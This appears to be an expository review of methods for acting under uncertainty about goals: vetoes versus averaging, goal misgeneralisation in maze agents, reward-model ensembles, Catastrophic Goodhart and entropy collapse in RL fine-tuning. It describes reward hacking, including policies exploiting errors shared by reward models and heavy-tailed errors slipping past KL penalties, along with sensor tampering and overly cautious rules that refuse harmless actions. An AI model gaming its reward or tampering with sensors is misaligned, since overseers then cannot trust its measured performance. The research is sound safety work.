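In one situation, a veto helps even though more evidence can't improve the average. Suppose one theory is about whether harm occurs and another is about whether the sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors, so the data can't show which is right. An agent that averages the theories might accept the risk of tampering. An agent that lets either theory veto an action will avoid tampering from the start, provided α is small enough for both theories to count and tampering counts as harm under the first.

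The main drawback is excessive caution. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. Armstrong gives an extreme example for a related rule, which judges each plan by its worst score under any candidate goal. In his example, just one of a trillion trillion features of the world is essential, and nobody knows which. An AI that averages over the goals will accept a tiny risk to one feature in return for a large benefit, while one that uses the worst case will refuse because it treats every feature as essential.

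Armstrong argues that any good reason for a veto can be built into the average instead. Suppose that, in the summary example, a veto blocks any reply that would be worth nothing to a plausible client. At 70/30, the veto leaves only the paragraph. A designer could get the same choice by replacing each 0 in the table with −10, which would lower the single line's average to −2.3. The penalty has the advantage of showing how much value is given up for caution, and the assistant would switch to the single line once it was more than about 96% sure that the client wanted brevity. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, just as the designer of a veto has to choose α.

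A veto may also require less of the set of candidates. One commenter on Demski's post observed that the set doesn't have to include the true goal, as long as some candidate rules out each plan that the true goal would. Several flawed candidates could together rule out all those plans, even if the true goal was too complicated for anyone to write down.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that combines averaging with a cut-off. Its Predictor is a model trained to estimate probabilities without any stake in what happens as a result. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without the answer. The system withholds the answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p / (1 − p)]. For example, a rise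 in risk from 1% to 2% is a difference of 0.70, while a risk of 30% either way is a difference of zero. The system can therefore answer questions in a dangerous situation if its answers don't add to the danger.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the training process, it is unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm by systematically underestimating risks. They measure harm using the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same prior and data, so the proof doesn't cover hazards that such a reasoner would also miss.

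## What happens when conditions change after training

Averages, vetoes and penalties all rely on evidence that a system gathers before it acts, and that evidence can go out of date. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets later. It can happen because the system's surroundings change, as when a delivery robot starts work in a new city, or because its own behaviour changes. As a language model trains against a learned reward function, its replies drift away from the kinds that people compared to build the function, so the function ends up scoring replies that nobody has checked.

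A spread of goals or actions might protect a system in both cases. But many of the methods researchers have tested also use a cautious rule, such as planning for the worst case, so it takes care to tell whether any protection came from the spread or the rule.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, because the right and wrong goals looked alike in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training, so a mouse that always goes to that corner scores almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else after training, the corner-seeking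 mouse still finds its way past the walls, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

The reward function in this example is correct, since it rewards only cheese. The mouse learns the wrong goal because mazes that separate the two goals are too rare to affect its training much. So a designer can specify the right objective and still get a system that pursues something else.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these rare mazes "distinguishing". Let α be their share of the training mazes. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy could pursue the corner perfectly in every maze. Such a policy loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss is at most α. With 1% distinguishing mazes, the corner-seeking mouse is within 0.01 of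 the best average. If every maze after training is distinguishing, it may lose nearly all of the possible return. The theorem shows only that training could end at such a policy. Whether it does depends on what is easiest to learn with the method used.

### Training on the mazes that matter

Their remedy is to change what training minimises. The regret of a policy π in a maze θ is the return it misses out on there:

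G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum runs over all policies. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any maze is as small as possible. In effect, the mouse trains against an opponent that picks the mazes where it falls furthest short. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese.

The guarantee has a short proof. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each maze. Its average regret is then also at most ε over any later mixture of mazes, however different from the training mixture.

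Part of the advantage comes from a stricter definition of "almost optimal". An agent with an average loss of 1% could fail completely in one maze out of a hundred, which a worst-case limit of 1% would rule out. The stricter standard is also harder to reach, so the theorem doesn't show how well real training methods would do.

The choice of regret also matters because an opponent that picked mazes for the lowest return would choose ones in which walls surround the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the lowest return can still produce the wrong goal when some mazes offer little reward to any agent.

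The experiments tested the idea on three tasks, with a grid of 15 × 15 squares. The last column shows the approximate share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed for the mouse to learn the right goal.

| Task | Most training mazes | Test mazes | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
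| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods kept a store of mazes with high regret and trained on those more often. In the corner task, all of them learned the right goal when only 1% of mazes were distinguishing. The most advanced method, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored mazes. When it was given the best possible score for each maze, it succeeded in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

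Outside a simple simulation, developers rarely know the best possible score, so the practical version of ACCEL used the highest score the mouse had achieved in a maze. With keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training. The mouse seldom got a high score by luck in distinguishing mazes with few chests, so its estimated regret there was too low and the opponent failed to select those mazes. The regret-based methods also couldn't use distinguishing mazes that never appeared, although ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them.

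The mouse in these experiments had one reward function and no uncertainty about it. The improvement came from a cautious rule that covered a wide range of mazes. The improvement also required a reward function that was correct in unusual mazes, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions are often wrong in such cases.

### Goals left over from earlier training

A system may also carry goals over from earlier training. Developers usually train language models in several stages with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether the last objective replaces the earlier ones, using agents that learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Their main analysis covered 108 agents. Twelve had trained on only one object, and the other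 96 had also gone through a second stage, usually with a different object.

Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts. They tested 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training determined them. When Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, the scores predicted the agent's favourite in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, excluding near-ties.

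After the second stage, the agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more strongly and learned to value the new feature less.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training adjusts the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, red already supplies half of the target, and red and ring split the other half equally. Red rises to 1.5, ring rises to 0.5 and cross stays at 1. The agent now values a red cross at 2.5 and a red ring at 2, so it would prefer its old goal to the new one.

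In the experiments, some features were easier to learn than others. Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours did, and black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence. Across a larger set of 298 agents, the fitted model predicted an agent's favourite object 88% of the time. A version that used only the last stage was right 77% of the time. A version that was given both goals but not their order was right 87% of the time, so the order usually made little difference.

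These results come from toy mazes, one type of neural network and a single training run per agent. They still show that training an agent on one objective after another can leave it with a mixture of values that nobody chose. One score per object describes that mixture fairly well, so the agent has something like a weighted sum of goals. The mixture gives no protection against new conditions.

### Lava that the designer never mentioned

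In the maze experiments, training could include the unusual cases once the adversary had found them. Designers also need a way to handle cases they never thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as a statement about the training environment. In the paper's best-known example, a robot learns to cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but its designer forgot about lava, which appears only after training.

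The robot assumes that the designer probably wrote a reward function that leads to good behaviour on the training maps. If R is the true reward function and R̃ is the one the designer wrote, then

p(R̃ | R) ∝ exp(β × R's score for the behaviour that R̃ produces in training),

where β measures how careful the designer is. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from R̃ to a probability for each possible R. The training maps contain no lava, so every possible value of lava explains the designer's choice equally well. If R̃ gives lava a value of 0, that tells the robot nothing about whether lava is safe.

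Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The route through the lava takes four steps, two of them on lava, and the route around it takes eight. The robot assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10.

| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Around the lava | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

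A robot that maximises average reward across the likely reward functions walks into the lava, just as it would if it took R̃ literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of those functions, and it went around the lava. The method needed both the sample and the worst-case rule. With R̃ alone, the worst case for the lava route would have been 6, and the rule would have sent the robot through the lava.

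A designer who expects unfamiliar terrain to be dangerous could instead assign a higher probability to bad outcomes there. If lava has a 60% chance of being worth −10 and a 20% chance of each other value, the lava route averages −2, so a robot that maximises the average also avoids it. Armstrong recommends the same approach for vetoes, but it requires the designer to think about unfamiliar terrain in advance. The worst-case rule requires less foresight, but it would also keep the robot away from useful new things, such as a bridge it has never seen.

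### Learning several answers and then choosing

A system can also use a spread of goals to find out which question to ask. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn introduced DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", for cases where several rules fit the training data equally well. Suppose every waterbird in a set of labelled photos is on water and every land bird is on land. A program that sorts the photos perfectly might have learned to recognise either the birds or the backgrounds.

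DivDis trains a neural network with several outputs, or heads, each of which must label the training photos correctly. Training also uses unlabelled photos from the new conditions, including some of waterbirds on land, and penalises the heads if one head's labels for these photos help to predict another's. One head may come to rely on the bird and another on the background. A person then labels a few photos to which the heads give different labels, and the system keeps the head that gets them right.

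The spread helps, even without a cautious rule, because disagreement among the heads reveals an ambiguity that a small amount of new evidence can settle. The same approach could in principle help the mouse. If one head valued cheese and another valued corners, a designer would need to judge only a maze or two in which they chose different routes. But the system needs examples from the new conditions before it has to act, and it ends up with only one hypothesis. If none of the heads has learned the right rule, the system can only keep the least bad one.

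### Many routes to the same goal

An agent that is certain of its goal can still vary how it pursues that goal, so a change in the world is less likely to block every approach. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained simulated robots to push a puck to a target and then put an obstacle in the way. A robot with ordinary training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A maximum-entropy robot, whose training also rewards randomness, had learned many routes, some of which still worked.

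Their earlier work on changed rewards did not cover changes in how the world responds to actions. The 2021 theorem does, but the agent has to train on a pessimistic version of its reward. If r is the original reward, which must be positive, and a task lasts T steps, the pessimistic reward is

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(next situation),

where H is the entropy of what happens after the action. Let J be the expected total of r̄ plus the policy's own entropy at each step. Then

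lowest expected return ≥ T × exp(J),

where the lowest return is over all the worlds that an opponent can create within a fixed budget. The opponent uses up its budget by making outcomes that were likely in training unlikely. It can spend the budget on a few large changes or many small ones. The budget covered by the theorem is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the task, so a more random policy has a guarantee against bigger changes.

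The theorem guarantees good results only on the original reward, not on the reward derived from it that the agent trained with. Calculating the entropy term requires knowing how the world works, unless the world is equally unpredictable everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine also note that their measure of change differs from the standard ones, so the guarantee may not cover the changes that engineers usually worry about. The logarithm in r̄ also adds caution of its own, because it makes a fall in reward from 2 to 1 as bad as a rise from 2 to 4 is good.

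The experiments fit the theory. In one, a robot had to put a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to the worst position it could find. Robots trained with and without maximum entropy both succeeded when the hole moved only slightly. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy robot succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In another experiment, the experimenters moved a puck partway through the task, and only the robot with the largest entropy bonus coped with large displacements.

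Adding random noise to an ordinary policy was a poor substitute for maximum-entropy training. In a navigation task with dangerous areas, noise helped the ordinary agent get past a new obstacle but also sent it into those areas. The maximum-entropy agent moved precisely near the danger and varied its route where it had room.

Randomising a robot's choices can improve its worst case without changing its average. Suppose a robot has two equally good routes and an obstacle blocks one of them. If an opponent places the obstacle after studying the robot's policy, a robot that always goes left never arrives, while one that tosses a coin arrives half the time. If the obstacle is equally likely to be on either route, both robots arrive half the time. A robot that could see the obstacle and change its plan would do better than either.

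### Tossing a coin between two treatments

Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, show that randomising between two options can halve the worst possible loss from a change in conditions. In their example, a doctor has past data on two treatments, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1. The true effects may have changed since then, by at most α in total. If the doctor gives everyone the same treatment, the worst possible change lowers the average outcome by α. If a coin toss decides each patient's treatment, a change to either treatment affects only half of the patients, so the worst possible loss is α/2.

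Suppose the treatments score 0.60 and 0.56 in the old data, and α is 0.1. Always using the better treatment guarantees a score of 0.50, while choosing by coin toss averages 0.58 on the old data and guarantees 0.53. The coin toss has the better guarantee whenever the gap between the treatments is smaller than α. If the second treatment scored 0.45, the coin toss would guarantee only 0.475, so the doctor should use the better treatment.

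An uneven mixture never beats both of these policies. If 70% of patients get the first treatment, the worst change affects only that treatment and lowers the average by 0.7α. The guarantee therefore changes at a steady rate as the share rises from 50% to 100%, so it is best at one end or the other.

Spreading behaviour across the two treatments with a coin toss reduces the possible loss here, but only a cautious doctor would do it. A doctor who maximised the expected outcome on the old data would always choose the treatment that scores 0.60. The coin toss loses 0.02 on average if nothing has changed, and it helps only if the change worsens the treatment the doctor would otherwise have chosen. The result also covers only two options and assumes a known limit on the size of the change.

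### When the policy outruns its reward model

Training a language model from human feedback can cause a shift even when the world stays the same. Developers first train a reward model on people's comparisons of replies, so that it can predict which replies people prefer. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, including some that it scores too highly. Past a certain point, the score keeps rising while the replies get worse, which is called overoptimisation.

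A common response is to train an ensemble of several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing this:

- The mean uses the average score.
- The worst case uses the lowest score.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

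Suppose five reward models give one reply scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another reply 1.5. The first reply has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because one model overrated it. The second reply has the higher worst-case score, 1.5 against 1. It also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance. With λ at 0.5, the first reply's variance of 4 lowers its score to 0, while the second reply has no variance and stays at 1.5.

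Coste and colleagues treated a much larger reward model's scores as correct, because asking people to judge every reply would have been expensive. They used its labels to train ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some tests they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They had a language model write up to 12,500 replies to a prompt and picked the one with the highest combined score from the ensemble.

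With clean labels, the ensembles did up to about 30% better than single reward models, and none of the three rules led to overoptimisation. With noisy labels, the ensembles did up to about 75% better, but only the two cautious rules avoided overoptimisation; the plain mean did not. So a spread of reward models was enough to prevent overoptimisation when the models were fairly accurate, but the rule for combining them had to be cautious when they weren't.

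Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which limited the language model's performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. For each task and model size, the researchers trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar replies. But in two of the tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 replies was best. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same mistakes.

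Ensembles with members from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than those whose members differed only in later training, and both worked better than a single reward model. But the language models still exploited errors that every member of an ensemble made. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

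The evidence on caution was also less favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score from several reward models generally worked worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. Using the lowest score also creates a technical problem, because comparisons between replies to the same prompt show only differences in reward. One model could therefore score every reply to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do and still fit the data perfectly, and its score would then always be the lowest. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained the models to keep their scores close to zero.

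### Errors that every reward model shares

A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, December 2026) explains both the success and the failure of averaging reward models. It assumes that n reward models are drawn independently from some training process, and that a language model is trained to the optimum on their mean with a KL penalty. As n grows, the language model's true reward approaches what it would get from training on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models.

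If the reward models are right on average, the language model approaches the best result possible with that penalty. If they share a bias, it approaches the result of training on the biased reward, and adding more reward models doesn't help. Averaging adds no caution, because the mean of n reward functions is itself a single reward function (the averaging identity). The ensemble is therefore a way of estimating one objective more accurately.

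The guarantee is weak when the KL penalty is small. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the effect of reward errors grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reply whose reward is 0.5 too high becomes 148 times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly rated reply. The proof of the 1/√n rate relies on a constant that, in the worst case, could be as large as 5 billion for rewards between −1 and 1 and a weight of 0.1. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many reward models they need.

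*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measures how much information extra judges add, where a judge is a reward model or a language model that scores replies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

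independent judges. In tests with language-model judges, four were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56, and at that level even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

Disagreement among judges can't reveal errors they all share. Suppose five judges all give a reply 8 out of 10. The reply might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 5 and have some feature that adds 3 points to every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the judges' scores can distinguish these cases, so developers need outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answer. This also limits the penalty for disagreement that Coste and colleagues used, because a reply receives no penalty when every judge overrates it by the same amount.

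The judges overrate the chosen reply more when there are more candidates to choose from, but the effect grows slowly. Under assumptions that rule out very extreme errors, the overrating grows at most in proportion to √(ln K), where K is the number of candidates. Going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies that limit by about 2.2.

Afrin and Shihab then compared ways of combining five judges' scores on 120 test problems in school mathematics, each with 32 candidate answers. Using the mean score led to a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems. Using the lowest score or penalizing disagreement each led to a correct answer on 10.8%, or one more problem. No rule was reliably better than the mean, but using five judges was slightly better than using one.

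This doesn't refute the earlier finding in favour of caution. The candidates came from a weak model that was right only 3% of the time, and a search over 32 answers is far less likely than one over 12,500 to find an answer that the judges wrongly favour. Together, the studies suggest that averaging helps whenever the judges' errors are partly independent, and that a cautious rule improves on averaging mainly when the search is long and individual judges make large errors that the others don't share. Caution can backfire if most of the judges are wrong, as in ROSA's noisy-judge test.

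### When a small KL penalty allows a huge error

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent these problems by keeping the language model close to replies that the reward model can judge. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this can fail completely if the reward errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme errors are rare but not extremely rare.

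Their proof uses a policy that behaves normally most of the time and occasionally produces a reply with an enormous error. If it produces an error of at least t with probability 1/t, the average reward rises by about 1 or more, however large t is. The table shows this policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, using natural logarithms. The reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

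| Error t | How often | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

When the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence by relying on rarer, larger errors. With still larger errors, it can raise the reward without limit while its replies stay almost the same and their real quality is no better than the reference policy's. With a light tail, the divergence doesn't shrink like this, so the penalty still constrains the policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the tails are light, quality is unbounded and the errors are independent of it, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit.

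Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that would get extremely high scores from one of the models. The best they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and real errors are probably not independent of quality. They also point out that only some of the policies that score well are harmful, so training might not find the harmful ones.

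An ensemble would not restore the guarantee. If one of five reward models overrates a reply by 1,000, the mean rises by 200, so the mean also has a heavy tail. Using the lowest score makes the exploit much rarer, because all five models have to make a huge error on the same reply, but it doesn't rule the exploit out. If each model independently overrates a reply by more than t with probability 1/t³, the chance that all five do is 1/t¹⁵, which still falls more slowly than any exponential.

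An upper limit on the reward rules it out, but would distort the goal if real value sometimes comes from rare, very large successes. A quantilizer is another solution, because it caps each reply's probability, which also limits how much a rare, enormous error can add to the average.

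## Why training stops exploring, and what keeps it going

Caps and penalties limit how far training moves a model from its reference policy, but they don't make it keep trying different things. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat whatever worked early on. Researchers use "entropy collapse" for a fast fall in the policy's entropy during training, and "mode collapse" for a model ending up giving only one or a few of many equally good answers.

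### How success narrows a policy

Many developers train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, often using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong answers.

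Suppose a model uses algebra in 50% of its attempts at a problem, a diagram in 30% and a guess in 20%, and only the guesses fail. Most of the right answers use algebra, so training reinforces algebra the most. Later groups of attempts then contain fewer diagrams relative to algebra, so training reinforces diagrams even less. If diagrams would have led to a better method on harder problems, the model is now less likely to find it.

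Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening to a small agent that answered questions by searching for information. Over 250 training steps, its average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070, measured with natural logarithms. Verma logged only the first and last values, so the path between them is unknown. Because entropy adds up over a reply, a 100-token reply at 0.188 per token is about as varied as a random pick from 150 million equally likely replies, compared with about 1,100 at 0.070.

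Training doesn't crash when this happens, but the answers in a group become near-copies that earn the same reward, so their advantages are all zero and the model stops learning from them. Verma treats falling entropy and vanishing advantages as two signs of the same failure. But advantages can also vanish without entropy falling, because eight quite different answers that are all right earn the same reward.

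### Which updates lower entropy

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. For a small change Δz in the scores, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz),

where the covariance is taken over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy by 0.022, and raising the unlikely token's score by 0.1 increases it by the same amount. But the model samples the likely token four times as often, so if both lead to right answers, most of the reinforcement lowers entropy.

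In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared this approximation with the actual changes between saved versions of 11 models during training. The approximation predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof and experiments that both point to tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the fall in entropy. Under standard settings, entropy fell faster when Jin and colleagues updated a model more times on each batch of answers. Training on less varied problems also tended to lower entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

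### Does accuracy have to cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple law to training runs that did nothing to protect entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the run. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and it can't exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, a fall in entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 37% to 48%. Using up the remaining 0.1 would add only two points.

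The law describes how ordinary training uses up entropy, but it doesn't limit what a model can learn. Jin and colleagues trained a model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition kept rising and passed that of a model trained without the bonus, whose entropy had collapsed. If accuracy could rise only when entropy fell, the model with the bonus should have stopped improving.

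Collapse also makes a model's confidence less informative. Before training, the model in these experiments usually gave right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap. Rewarding entropy reduced this effect, and penalizing entropy made it worse.

### Do trained models lose solutions?

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves within k attempts, can show whether the model has lost solutions it once had. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50%, but pass@64 falls to 50%.

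*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. Trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts but worse with many. The researchers concluded that training mostly made models sample more efficiently from solutions they could already produce.

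One reply is that a correct final answer doesn't prove correct reasoning. With hundreds of attempts, a base model may sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted answers only when the reasoning was also correct, and the trained models kept their advantage. Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *ProRL* (2025) reported that much longer training on a wider range of tasks let a model solve some problems that its base model never solved, however many times it tried.

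Yu and colleagues report more recent figures for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a standard mathematics test with one attempt and with 64. KL-Cov is GRPO with an extra KL penalty on the tokens that lower entropy the most. GTPO is another variant of GRPO, and in these runs the model's entropy fell almost to zero early in GTPO training.

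| Training | 3B, one answer | 3B, 64 attempts | 7B, one answer | 7B, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 68.6 | 94.0 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

Training greatly improved single answers but had little effect on results with 64 attempts, except with GTPO, which clearly made them worse. No trained 7B model beat its base model at 64 attempts, though one tied, while four of the six trained 3B models did slightly better than theirs. Each method had only one run, so differences of a point or less mean little. These results support Yue and colleagues' view that training mostly improves sampling, but also show that it doesn't always lose solutions. The loss matters most when someone can check many answers and keep the best, because a user who gets one answer from the 7B model is much better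 off after training.

### When the objective itself calls for one answer

A poor training method can converge on one answer too early even if the objective would allow several. But the objective's optimum can also have almost no variety, in which case a better training method only reaches that optimum sooner.

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy π* gives any two replies the probability ratio

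π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] × exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β),

where π₀ is the reference policy and R is the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that developers commonly set β to 0.001. If two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward just 0.1 higher, the optimum makes it e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, which is more than 2.6 × 10⁴³.

When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so they keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. If one was 15 times as likely as the other before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, whatever the value of β. This happens even when the model has found both answers, so it isn't a failure of exploration.

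If the rarer reply has the higher reward, β determines which reply the model is more likely to give. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a reply with a reward of 0.75 starts out about 6.7 times as likely as a reply with a reward of 1. At the optimum, the two are equally likely only when β is 0.13. If β is higher, the familiar reply is still more likely than the better one.

Their fix, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards so that all good replies end up equally likely. The designer sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. In each batch, the trainer picks the good reply z that the reference policy makes most likely. Every good reply y then gets the reward

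R̄(y) = R(z) + β ln [π₀(z) / π₀(y)],

and replies below the threshold keep their original reward. Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 15% and 1%. With β at 0.001, the rarer one gets a bonus of 0.001 × ln 15, or about 0.0027. That tiny bonus is enough to cancel the 15-to-1 advantage at the optimum.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a model that had to write either 1 or 2, with equal rewards. Across penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model already preferred. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, MARA's answers scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, depending on the type of KL penalty. GRPO's answers scored 1.32. MARA's answers were also more varied on two of three measures. The gains in drug design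 were small. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method.

MARA is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model than when a program can check the answers. The KL penalty protects against strange replies that the reward model overrates. MARA removes that protection for every reply above the threshold, because it raises the reward most for the replies the reference policy makes least likely.

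### Popular answers pull ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace collapse to another feature of ordinary training. They study a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and adjusts its scores in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and advantage aᵢ (here its reward minus the average), then

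d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, so if two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one's lead grows.

Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a wrong one has 50%. The right answers start at a ratio of 1.5 to 1. According to the equation, the ratio reaches about 2.2 to 1 when errors fall to 10%, and about 4.8 to 1 when they fall to 1%. It never quite stops growing, but it grows more slowly as errors become rare, because the advantage of being right shrinks towards zero.

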